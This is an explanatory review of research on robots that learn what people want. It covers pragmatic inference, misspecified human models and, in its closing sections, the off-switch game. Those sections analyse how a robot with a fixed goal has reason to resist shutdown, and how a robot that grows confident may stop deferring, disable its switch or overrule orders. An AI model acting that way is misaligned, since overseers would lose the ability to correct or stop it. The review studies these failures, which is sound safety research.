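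| What the person wants | Expected points for a block at the side | Expected points for a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

For someone who wants the tall shape, starting with a block on top is now better than starting at the side, because the robot is then much less likely to ruin the shape. Each shape now has its own best opening move, so a robot that reasons this way can treat a block at the side as a sign that the person wants the low shape. If the person always makes the best move, one round of reasoning removes the limit on the robot's belief in the low shape, which rises from 0.25 to 1.

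The result holds for what Lazarski and Fisac call action-separable games. Each goal must have best moves that no other goal shares, and a team making those moves must still be able to score as well as one that knew the goal from the start. The paperclip game fails the second condition because the person gives up a little to send the signal. Waiting in the cooking game also fails it if the lost turn delays the meal. When both conditions hold and both players are highly rational, Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round gives the best joint plan for the whole game, however many steps remain. Their algorithm can also check the conditions, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player.

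The result depends heavily on the rationality condition. With the numbers in the table, a person with β = 5 would raise the pragmatic robot's belief in the low shape to 0.86, but a person with β = 2 would raise it only to 0.55. The result also depends on how erratic the imagined literal robot is. If that robot's rationality parameter is 10 instead of 1, it almost always finishes the tall shape whatever the person does. The person then has very little reason to prefer one opening move, and at β = 5 a block at the side raises the belief only to 0.29, below the ceiling of 0.4 that the reasoning was meant to remove. Lazarski and Fisac derive how fast the person's rationality must grow to prevent this.

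They demonstrate the method by computing the robot's beliefs in the block game and report no experiment with people. Someone building a real tower might put the block at the side because it was easier to reach, or might remove a misplaced block, which this game doesn't allow.

### When the person isn't teaching

A pragmatic robot infers more from each action, so it can make larger errors if the person wasn't trying to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption is safer when the robot doesn't know whether someone is teaching. They compare the four combinations of a literal or pedagogic person with a literal or pragmatic robot, in any game where both players have the same goal.

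Suppose a quarter of people in the block game want the low shape and the robot knows this. The table shows how often each robot would finish the right shape if nobody made mistakes.

| Person | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | 75% | 100% |
| Acts alone | 75% | 62.5% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right three quarters of the time. The pragmatic robot always builds the right shape for a pedagogic person. With people who act alone, it builds the low shape for everyone who wants it, but also for half of those who want the tall one and happen to start at the side.

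Milli and Dragan prove that the four results always come in this order, although neighbouring ones can be equal. With a pedagogic person, a pragmatic robot does at least as well as a literal one because it makes the best response to that person. A literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal person, who acts alone, because teaching is supposed to improve the result. With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as a pragmatic one. Treating a literal person as pedagogic is therefore never better than treating a pedagogic person as literal, whatever the task.

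Whether a robot should be literal or pragmatic still depends on how many people are pedagogic. In the block game, the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than a third of people are. The proof ranks the two mistakes but doesn't show how likely the robot is to make each one.

Milli and Dragan therefore reused the data from Ho and colleagues' coloured tiles. Each robot watched a recorded route and guessed which of the eight sets of rules applied. As the proof suggests, a pragmatic robot watching people who were only doing the task was significantly less accurate than a literal robot watching people who were showing it. When both robots watched people who were showing the task, the pragmatic robot was still slightly less accurate, though not significantly. With simulated people who followed the pedagogic model exactly, it had been more accurate than the literal robot.

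Some people in the showing group may not have been teaching in the way the model assumes, since the pedagogic model described only 70 per cent of the group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. With 90 per cent accuracy, the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so the mixture can't be the whole explanation. Real people must also have departed from the model in other ways, which lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's.

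A more accurate model of people does not necessarily make the robot better at inferring what they want. Milli and Dragan tried a model in which each move follows either the pedagogic or the literal rule with some probability. It predicted people's moves much better than either rule alone, but the pragmatic robot was no better at guessing the task. A model can improve its predictions by capturing details that are the same for every task, such as how often people pause, but these details do not help the robot tell the tasks apart.

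Milli and Dragan also give a small numerical example. In a version adapted to the table, two of the three people who want the fork nod and one shrugs, while two of the six who want the spoon shrug and four frown, so only a shrug is ambiguous.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that someone who wants the spoon shrugs | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability that someone who wants the spoon frowns | 2/3 | 1/3 |
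| Robot's belief in the spoon after a shrug | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability given to the right task in all nine cases | 0.125 | 0.148 |

Both models correctly describe the people who want the fork. Model A makes the observed signals four times as probable overall, but Model B is better at inferring what people want. (The published proof gives 0.099 for Model B, apparently a misprint, since that would reverse the conclusion.) The example works only because the robot assumes that the fork and the spoon are equally popular, when twice as many people want the spoon. If the robot started with the right proportions, Model A would give 0.148 and Model B 0.128. So a robot may do badly because its initial belief is wrong, even if it has the better model of how people behave.

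Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge the concern that pragmatic robots may be more sensitive to whether a person intends to teach. They reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do and therefore gives them more control over the result, however accurate its model is. In the block game, someone who wants the low shape can always get it from the pragmatic robot and never from the literal one.

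The advantage is clearest when the robot's initial belief is wrong. Suppose half of people want the low shape, but the robot believes only a quarter do. The literal robot would build the tall shape for everyone and be right 50 per cent of the time. The pragmatic robot would be right 75 per cent of the time, even if nobody was teaching. Milli and Dragan's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes the literal robot responds as well as possible to a literal person, which this one does not.

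The reply is weaker for someone who doesn't know how the robot interprets them. A person who wants the tall shape but puts a block at the side loses that shape, though the move looked harmless. They can avoid the mistake next time, whereas someone teaching the literal robot has no better move to learn. This difference favours the pragmatic robot if the two will work together often. For a single demonstration by a stranger, Milli and Dragan's data give more reason to use the literal one. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of assuming that teachers are skilled. Their data come from recorded routes, though, so they can't show what people would do after seeing how a robot reacted.

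### What the teacher thinks the robot has learned

Teachers can usually judge a robot's beliefs only from its behaviour, which can mislead them. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots and compares when each robot updated what it had learned to when the teacher would have thought it did. Some robots never learned during the study, some learned once after all the teaching, and others learned between attempts or combined several of these schedules with continuous learning.

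Teachers adapted even to robots that weren't learning. In several of the studies, the robot followed a script but moved its gaze or reacted as though it was learning. Teachers responded by exaggerating their movements and adjusting their timing, although this had no effect on what the robot did later.

Robots can also use this tendency to get better lessons. In one experiment that Dallas and colleagues discuss, a robot either changed its position between demonstrations or stayed where it was. Both versions learned only after the teaching had finished. People who taught the moving robot gave more varied demonstrations and thought variety was more important. In another study, people who gave all their demonstrations before the robot learned anything tended to repeat themselves. When the robot learned during the teaching and asked for particular demonstrations, the teaching was faster and less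 tiring.

Dallas and colleagues describe the review as preliminary. They took their studies from the reference list of a single earlier article, and the studies differ in too many ways for the review to isolate the effect of when the robot learned. Still, the review gives good reason to doubt that teachers know what a robot believes, which the assistance-game models mostly assume.

A pragmatic robot could easily misread a teacher who doesn't realise what it has understood. Suppose that after two button presses the robot is almost certain the teacher wants the fork moved, but its camera is still pointing at the spoon. The teacher thinks it hasn't understood and presses again. If the robot assumes the teacher knows it is already sure about the fork, it will look for some other meaning in the third press, such as approval of where the fork is now. A robot with a nested model like the one Woodward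 and Wood proposed could consider that the teacher had misjudged it. It would be much simpler for the robot to turn its camera towards the fork after the second press, so that the teacher could see it had understood.

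## Wrong inferences from a wrong model of the teacher

A teacher may press the button a third time because the robot's camera is pointing the wrong way. The robot's model leaves out this reason for pressing, so the fault is in the model, not the teacher. The robot can't distinguish this press from a slip of the finger using one signal alone. More signals will correct for a slip but not for a fault in the model.

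Misspecification is a mismatch between the human model and the actual person. It remains however many signals the robot collects, whereas noise, which is variation the model already allows for, averages out over many signals.

### Becoming certain of something false

Suppose a robot is laying a hundred places and puts a fork beside each plate. It considers two possibilities. Either the teacher is happy with where it puts the forks and will press the approval button for 60 per cent of them, or the teacher wants the forks somewhere else but will still press it for 20 per cent, by accident or out of politeness.

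If the teacher is happy, the first few signals may still mislead the robot. Three presses in the first ten places would favour the wrong possibility by almost 5 to 1, and the chance of three or fewer presses is about 5 per cent. By the hundredth place such a start hardly matters, because 60 presses and 40 silences favour the right possibility by about 4 × 10¹⁶ to 1.

Now suppose the teacher wants the forks beside the plates with the prongs facing up, and the robot has no variable for which way up a fork lies. A quarter of the forks happen to land upside down. The teacher never approves of those and presses for 60 per cent of the rest, or 45 per cent of all the forks. Each press multiplies the odds that the teacher is happy by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and each silence multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.8 = ½. After 45 presses and 55 silences, the odds are:

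3⁴⁵ × (½)⁵⁵ ≈ 82,000 to 1

The robot is now almost certain that the teacher is happy with its work, and it will keep laying a quarter of the forks upside down. Another hundred places would raise the odds to nearly 7 billion to 1.

This happens because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. In the long run, the belief settles on whichever hypothesis has the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's actual behaviour. For actual probabilities p and predicted probabilities q, this is:

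D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x))

The divergence is 0.046 for the hypothesis that predicts 60 per cent and 0.159 for the one that predicts 20 per cent. The difference of 0.113 is the average evidence per signal, and e to the power of 100 × 0.113 gives the 82,000. Both hypotheses are wrong, but the evidence favouring the 60 per cent hypothesis over the other keeps growing with more signals because its predictions are closer to the truth.

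The robot's conclusion changes at a press rate of about 38.7 per cent. With enough signals, it will become convinced that the forks are in the wrong place if the teacher presses 38 per cent of the time, but that everything is fine if the teacher presses 40 per cent of the time.

### What the model can get wrong

| Error in the model | Example | What the robot concludes |
|---|---|---|
| The true task is missing | A person pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot has no variable for distance from people | They want the arm nearer the table |
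| The rationality parameter is wrong | A person often grabs the wrong plates, and the robot assumes they choose carefully | They hardly mind which plates they use |
| The options are wrong | A shopper notices only one of two packs of peanuts | They prefer that pack to the other |
| Repeated signals count as independent | One push lasts a second, and the robot records it 60 times | The evidence is overwhelming |
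| A systematic bias counts as random error | A person always takes the nearest plates | They don't much like the plates in the cupboard |

The rationality parameter β matters because behaviour reveals only the product of β and the difference in value between two options. Suppose a person picks ceramic plates over paper ones 73 per cent of the time, which makes this product 1. If their β is 1, the ceramic plates are worth 1 more to them. A robot that assumes a β of 3 will estimate the difference as 0.33. If fetching the ceramic plates takes time worth 0.5, this robot will bring the paper ones, and watching more dinners will make it more confident in its wrong estimate.

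Counting one signal many times makes the robot certain too soon, though it doesn't by itself point the robot towards the wrong answer. If the teacher in the fork example judges the forks in batches of ten and gives each batch one response, the hundred signals contain only ten judgements. The evidence should then be about 3 to 1, but a robot that counts all hundred signals separately will calculate it as 82,000 to 1.

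Systematic bias is harder to deal with because it looks much like a preference. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used randomly generated decision problems and a driving task to compare robots that knew what kind of irrationality a simulated person had with robots that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10. Using the wrong model did far more damage than any difference between the kinds of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person looks at most four steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because they can't see the one further away. The Boltzmann model can explain this only if the nearby reward is nearly as good as the distant one, or better.

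Suppose paper plates are worth 1, and ceramic plates are worth 2 but take five steps to fetch. A person with a discount factor of 0.8 per step values the ceramic plates at 2 × 0.8⁵ = 0.66 and takes the paper ones. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 wrongly concludes that the ceramic plates are worth less than about 1.3. If it knew the person's actual discount factor, it would conclude only that they are worth less than about 3, which is true.

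### Pushing a robot about something it can't represent

The clearest experiments on a missing task involve people pushing a robot arm. In an earlier method by Andrea Bajcsy and others, the robot gives each path a cost, which is a weighted sum of features such as the arm's distance from the table. When a person pushes the arm, the robot works out what path the push would lead to and changes its weights:

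θ′ = θ − α · (Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path))

Here θ is the list of weights, Φ is the total of each feature along a path, and α sets how fast the robot learns. Pushing the arm down reduces its distance from the table, so the robot penalizes that distance more and stays low afterwards.

The rule assumes that every push is meant to change a feature the robot knows. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes the arm away from her body when the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also changes the arm's height a little, so the robot learns to move closer to the table. The person then has to correct that as well.

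Their remedy is to estimate β from each push instead of fixing it in advance. They call the estimate situational confidence in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), which extends the work. If someone wanted to lower the arm, they would presumably push it straight down. A hard sideways push that happens to lower it slightly is a wasteful way of doing this, so it was probably about something else. The estimate is:

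β̂ = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in the push, and λ is the weight on human effort. Take k = 7 and λ = 1, and suppose the actual push has a squared size of 10. If a push of squared size 9 would have had the same effect, β̂ is 3.5. If 2 would have been enough, β̂ is 0.44.

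To find out which values of β̂ count as low, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people push a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. They told each person which feature to correct: the height above the table, the distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They then recalculated β̂ as if the robot had known only some of these features. The values were close to zero when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and higher and more varied when the robot had it. The difference is significant (p = 0.0017), but the test has 521 degrees of freedom with only 12 people. It appears to count the same push many times with different sets of features, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests.

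The robot uses these data to estimate the probability that a push is about something it knows, and scales its learning accordingly. If a β̂ this low is four times as common among pushes the robot can't explain as among those it can, and the two kinds were equally likely beforehand, that probability is 20 per cent, so the robot changes its weights by roughly a fifth of the usual amount. The full rule also depends on how far the push moved the features.

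In the main experiment, 12 people taught the arm to carry a cup to a table. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Everyone saw the path they were supposed to teach, then did each task with both a robot that learned fully from every push and one that estimated its confidence.

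When the robot lacked the feature, estimating confidence brought its path significantly closer to the right one (p = 0.001), and its weights fluctuated less as it learned (p = 0.0025). When it had the feature, neither measure differed significantly. In a questionnaire, people reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated its confidence. The published p-value is 0.0046, but the reported degrees of freedom imply about 0.02, which is still significant.

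This is good evidence that a robot can avoid learning the wrong lesson from a push, but both papers report the same experiment, so it counts only once. Ten of the 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and the robot had already collected data on pushes about these same features. A household robot would have no such data for features its designers hadn't thought of.

### What estimating confidence costs

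Ignoring a push keeps a robot from learning the wrong thing, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person meant to teach. Without a feature for the cup's angle, it could not learn to hold the cup upright, so the person would have to correct it again next time. The robot may also ignore a clumsy push about a feature it does have. The experiment found no significant sign of this, but with only 12 participants it could have missed a small effect.

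Ideally the robot would keep a joint belief over its weights and β, but updating that belief was too slow while someone was pushing the arm, so Bobu and colleagues estimated β first and then the weights. They wanted the robot to respond 60 times a second, but planning a new path took longer than a sixtieth of a second, and the robot didn't register further pushes until it had finished. Ignoring pushes during planning also makes the robot less likely to count one long push as dozens of separate ones.

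Full demonstrations left enough time to compute the joint belief. Another 12 people guided the arm from a shelf to a table while it held a cup. The robot's model included efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop, with 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

| What people tried to do | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | The right feature with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
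| Keep the cup away from their body, which the robot had no feature for | Low confidence in every combination |
| The same, from a different starting position | Avoiding the laptop, with high confidence, from some of the demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right feature from all 12 |

The third row shows the main weakness. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot could explain them well, but wrongly, as attempts to avoid the laptop. Other people took a direct route past the laptop, and the robot correctly had low confidence in its explanations of those paths. With all 12 demonstrations, it still favoured the laptop explanation, though less confidently. If every teacher had kept clear of the laptop, the robot would have had no evidence against that explanation.

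In the last row, the robot had the right feature, but people didn't behave as the model predicted. Moving the cup down immediately and keeping it there gives the lowest total distance from the table. Most people lowered it gradually, which probably felt more natural. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people behave, because both produce a low estimate of β.

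### Options the person never had

A robot can know every possible task and still be wrong about what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it.

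If the robot knew the shopper had only one option, it would learn nothing about their preferences from the purchase, since they would have chosen that pack whatever they preferred. If it assumes the shopper compared both packs, every purchase makes it more confident that they like the flashy one.

The robot can even learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person can reach only two plates, one with two chips and one with three, and takes the one with two. The robot is unsure whether the person likes or dislikes chips, so each chip either adds 1 to a plate's value for them or subtracts 1, and β is 1.

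| Plates the robot thinks the person chose from | Belief that the person likes chips |
|---|---|
| Two chips or three (correct) | 27% |
| No chips, two or three | 69% |
| No chips or two | 88% |

In the last row, the robot believes the person chose a chipped plate over a perfect one. It also doesn't know about the worse plate they actually rejected, so nothing in its list is evidence against this belief.

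Freedman and colleagues tested such errors on simulated people who crossed four grids containing lava. Each simulated person gave the best demonstration from the set available to them, but the robot assumed a different set. The table shows the average reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right set. A negative number means that the robot with the wrong set did better.

| Was the best demonstration available to the person? | The robot's list of options | Mean loss |
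|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some added | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some added | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes about the options didn't change what the robot did. The large average in the last row comes from a few runs with very large losses. There were 24 runs of each kind, and the worst loss was 24.7, so a single run appears to account for half of that average. In such cases the robot can conclude that the person wants more lava, because the option they chose is the worst one on the robot's list, as with the chipped plate.

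The first two rows mirror each other exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and each list is equally likely to be the robot's or the person's. Swapping the lists then turns any loss into an equal gain. This average doesn't rule out a loss for a particular robot, whose designer didn't draw its list at random.

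They suggest giving the robot a long list of possible actions to make the worst cases less likely. The plates example supports this, since adding the missing plate lowers the robot's false belief from 88 to 69 per cent. But a longer list can also distort the inference if it counts nearly identical actions as separate options, and it doesn't help a robot that overlooks what the person failed to notice. In another simulation, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, perhaps because "goal" sounds like the end. The robot also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and this one addition made it infer the wrong preferences and lose 0.67.

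### How accurate the human model has to be

No human model will be exactly right, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a small error in the model can lead to a large error in what the robot infers. They consider people who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as every possible position for a fork. For any human model and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but whose preferences are so far from what the robot infers that the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

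The construction relies on a person who behaves very oddly. For example, people who want the fork far to the left might sometimes place it exactly 7.3141 inches to the right. This covers such a narrow range that it barely affects the overall distribution of placements. But if the robot's only demonstration is a fork 7.3141 inches to the right, the robot will infer that the person wants forks on the right. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the odd behaviour has to coincide exactly with the robot's data.

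They also prove a more encouraging result, which requires the probability of each action to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising the value of the fork makes someone less likely to pick up the spoon, raising it further must not make the spoon more likely again. Under this condition:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2 / c) · E[D(actual behaviour ‖ model)]

Here θ* is the true reward, θ̃ is the reward the robot infers, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.1, the expected squared error is at most 0.4, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.63. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, so the divergence must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the limit on the distance.

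The limit is useless if the human model gives zero probability to something people do, because the divergence is then infinite. The theorem also assumes that the robot can represent the true reward and that the right human model would identify it, so it covers errors about how people behave but not the upside-down forks or the push away from the body. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails, and warn that relying on the limit in such a case could lead to catastrophic errors that nobody notices.

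For specific biases, the guarantees can be very loose. If a person discounts the future by γ* and the model assumes γ̃, the average divergence is at most:

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

The formula gives 50 for five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount of 0.9 and a true discount of 0.8. A divergence that large would allow almost any behaviour, so the formula shows only that the error shrinks as the two discounts get closer.

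In experiments on three small grids, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too much about immediate rewards, and small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer where the pad was. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that expected near-perfect play would infer the wrong location.

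Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the ten players, then gradually mixed its behaviour into the robot's human model. The error in the pad's position fell as the mixture became more human. It had to end at or near zero, because the model and the "person" were then the same network, so the informative result is that the error didn't jump along the way. But the robot had to infer only one number, and the network averaged over ten players who may each have had their own habits.

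### Errors that any amount of data would leave

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors would do no harm if the robot had unlimited data. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. They treat a human model as a function f that turns a reward into behaviour, and the actual person as another function g. The model tolerates this person if:

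f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent

Any reward the robot settles on has to be equivalent to the true one. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The looser standard requires both rewards to make the same policies optimal, while the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

They prove that three kinds of change to the rewards keep this order. You can multiply every reward by the same positive number. You can add a bonus for reaching a state and take it back, suitably discounted, when the person leaves. You can also move reward between the possible results of an action, as long as its average stays the same. If a model would identify the order correctly for a person who fits it, it will also do so for exactly those people whose behaviour it would predict after such a change to their rewards.

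A single wrong β can be harmless. Tripling β has the same effect as tripling every reward, which doesn't change their order, so a robot that assumes a β of 1 will rank everything correctly for a person with a β of 3. It still goes wrong if it weighs the inferred rewards against something it knows separately, like the time needed to fetch the ceramic plates.

This tolerance disappears if β varies between situations. Suppose getting the glasses right is worth 1 to a person and getting the cutlery right is worth 2, but they choose glasses carefully (β = 3) and cutlery carelessly (β = 1). A robot that assumes β is always 1 will infer that the glasses are worth 3 and the cutlery 2. If it has time for only one, it will choose the glasses, even though the person values the cutlery more. Its model still predicts exactly how often the person chooses correctly, which is 95 per cent of the time for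 the glasses and 88 per cent for the cutlery.

A model that assumes people always act optimally can't meet the stricter standard of recovering a person's full ranking of plans, even if the assumption is true. Someone who always chooses the best plan never reveals how they rank the others.

These results are exact, but they do not distinguish a reward that is almost right from one that is completely wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) addresses the size of the error. For a designer, the 2022 framework is most useful as a warning that a model of a person can fit all of that person's behaviour and still give the wrong reward.

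### Detecting and repairing the error

Giving the robot more possible tasks corrects the error if the right task is among them. Otherwise, it may only make the error harder to see. Suppose the designer of the fork-laying robot adds a hypothesis that predicts presses 50 per cent of the time but still leaves out the prongs. After 45 presses in a hundred, the data favour this hypothesis over the one that predicted 60 per cent by 58 to 1. The robot is still wrong, but its predictions are now close enough that nobody is likely to notice. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem, because a large enough set of tasks will nearly always contain something that explains a single demonstration. Ruling out the false explanations takes more demonstrations, and more varied ones.

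Learning the human model from data addresses a different problem, which is that the assumptions about how people behave may be wrong. Skalse and Abate note that behaviour generated from the standard models differs observably from real human behaviour, so those models have room for improvement. A learned model may still fail with people who behave differently from its training data, as Woodward and colleagues' network-trained assistant did in some games. Laidlaw and colleagues' 2025 Minecraft assistant helped real people after practising with a simulated builder. But they tested only one version with real people, the one trained with their most realistic builder, so the experiment doesn't show how much less helpful the assistant would have been with a worse human model. More accurate predictions also don't guarantee better inferences, as Milli and Dragan found and as the glasses and cutlery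 example illustrates.

Checking predictions against behaviour takes little effort and would catch the original fork error. The robot's preferred hypothesis predicted about 60 presses in a hundred, give or take 5. Under that hypothesis, the chance of 45 or fewer is less than 1 in 500, and the other hypothesis fits even worse, so the robot should suspect that both are wrong. Freedman and colleagues describe an even simpler case, where the person does something the robot thought was impossible. But the check misses any wrong explanation that fits well, such as avoiding the laptop. The block game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* has the same problem, because a block at the side fits either shape and gives the robot no reason for doubt. A failed check also doesn't show which assumption to change.

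Asking the teacher can settle that, but a robot that uses its own uncertainty to decide when to ask won't ask when it most needs to. After a hundred forks, it puts the chance of being wrong at about 1 in 82,000. If the penalty for asking a question is 0.2, the robot will ask only if the penalty for a mistake is more than 16,000. It would be better for the robot to stop and ask when β is low for every task it can represent, as Bobu and colleagues suggest. The question also has to be open enough to reveal the problem. If the fork is upside down, "Should the fork be further left?" will never reveal it, but "What's wrong with this one?" might, if the robot can make sense of the answer.

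When a robot can't ask, it can act more cautiously. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* leaves out very unlikely moves, such as placing a block far from the others, partly because a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence in its interpretation and not act. This is reasonable when doing nothing is safe. In the cup experiments, though, an arm that learned nothing from a push returned to its original path, so it would come back towards a person who had pushed it away from their body. Stopping would be safer with a cup of coffee, but perhaps not with a pan about to boil over. A designer therefore has to choose a fallback for each situation in advance, and may overlook the same things that were missing from the robot's model.

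## Accepting correction and influencing the teacher

If a designer has overlooked something, the teacher may still be able to stop the robot, as long as the robot lets them. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, because it can't reach the goal once it is switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is "dead".

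In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is unsure what people want. In their game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Acting at once stands for anything that bypasses the person's control, including disabling the switch.

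### The argument for waiting

1. The robot's only aim is to get the person what they want.
2. It thinks its planned action could be good or bad for them.
3. The person knows which, and stops the robot only if the action is bad.
4. Waiting for the person's decision costs nothing.
5. Waiting is therefore better than acting at once or switching itself off, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch.

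Suppose a robot is clearing up after dinner and plans to pour away some leftover soup. Pouring it away is worth 2 if the teacher wants a clean pan and −3 if they were saving the soup, and the robot thinks the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Pouring the soup away at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the teacher lets it pour in the first case and stops it in the second, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4.

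The teacher's decision gives the robot information, as an answer to a question would, and the gain of 0.9 is the value of that information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person makes no mistakes, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both outcomes.

The switch has to depend on what the teacher wants. If the teacher decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 0.25, and the robot would do better to pour the soup away.

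### People who press the wrong button

If the teacher makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth:

1.4 · (1 − e) − 0.9 · e = 1.4 − 2.3e

This is more than 0.5 only while e is below about 0.39. With a less reliable teacher, the robot should act without waiting.

A fixed error rate is a crude model because people take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model the person as Boltzmann-rational. At β = 1, this teacher would let the robot pour 88 per cent of the time when they want a clean pan and stop it 95 per cent of the time when they want the soup. Waiting would be worth 1.19 and would remain the best choice for any β above about 0.19.

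They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π is the probability that the person lets the robot act, and π′ is how steeply this rises with the value of the action. A correction is when the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and the person's decisions depend more closely on the action's value. The second term is the robot's expected loss if corrections came at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is nearly certain about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer them an off switch.

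A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot less certain than its evidence justifies is more willing to wait but produces less value, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### When the robot becomes confident

As the robot learns, it expects to gain less from waiting:

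| Belief that pouring is right | Value of acting | Value of waiting for an error-free teacher | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 1.995 | 1.998 | 0.15% |

The robot accepts correction because it is uncertain, but it also has a reason to remove that uncertainty. If the teacher is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the robot stops waiting for the teacher once it is 97 per cent sure. This objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference, after an article on the website Arbital.

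A small penalty for waiting has a similar effect. If interrupting the teacher carries a penalty of 0.2, the robot stops waiting at about 93 per cent, even if the teacher never makes a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave with showing that the original results hold only if feedback carries no penalty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a source of information other than the teacher might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. If a note on the fridge shows whether the teacher is saving the soup, reading the note is worth 1.4, compared with 1.285 for waiting for a teacher with a 5 per cent error rate.

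One reply, made by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, is that a robot should stop deferring once it knows better. Their robot receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. Suppose a teacher wants ceramic plates at dinner but asks for paper ones by mistake one evening in five. An obedient robot brings paper plates on those evenings, while a robot that has watched enough dinners brings the ceramic ones anyway.

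Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. In the long run, it follows only the orders that are right. In their simulations, less rational people eventually gained more from the robot's independence, but the robot took longer to learn from them.

These proofs assume the robot's model is right. The robot in the upside-down fork example reached odds of 82,000 to 1 in favour of a false conclusion. With the soup's payoffs, a robot that confident would overrule anyone who made mistakes more often than about once in 55,000 decisions.

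### Obedience under a wrong model

Now suppose the teacher makes no mistakes and asks for paper plates only when children are coming, which is one evening in five. A robot with no variable for children gets orders for paper plates as often as before, treats these orders as mistakes, and brings ceramic plates every time. If ceramic plates are worth 3 less than paper ones on those evenings, the robot loses an average of 0.6 per dinner compared with one that follows orders.

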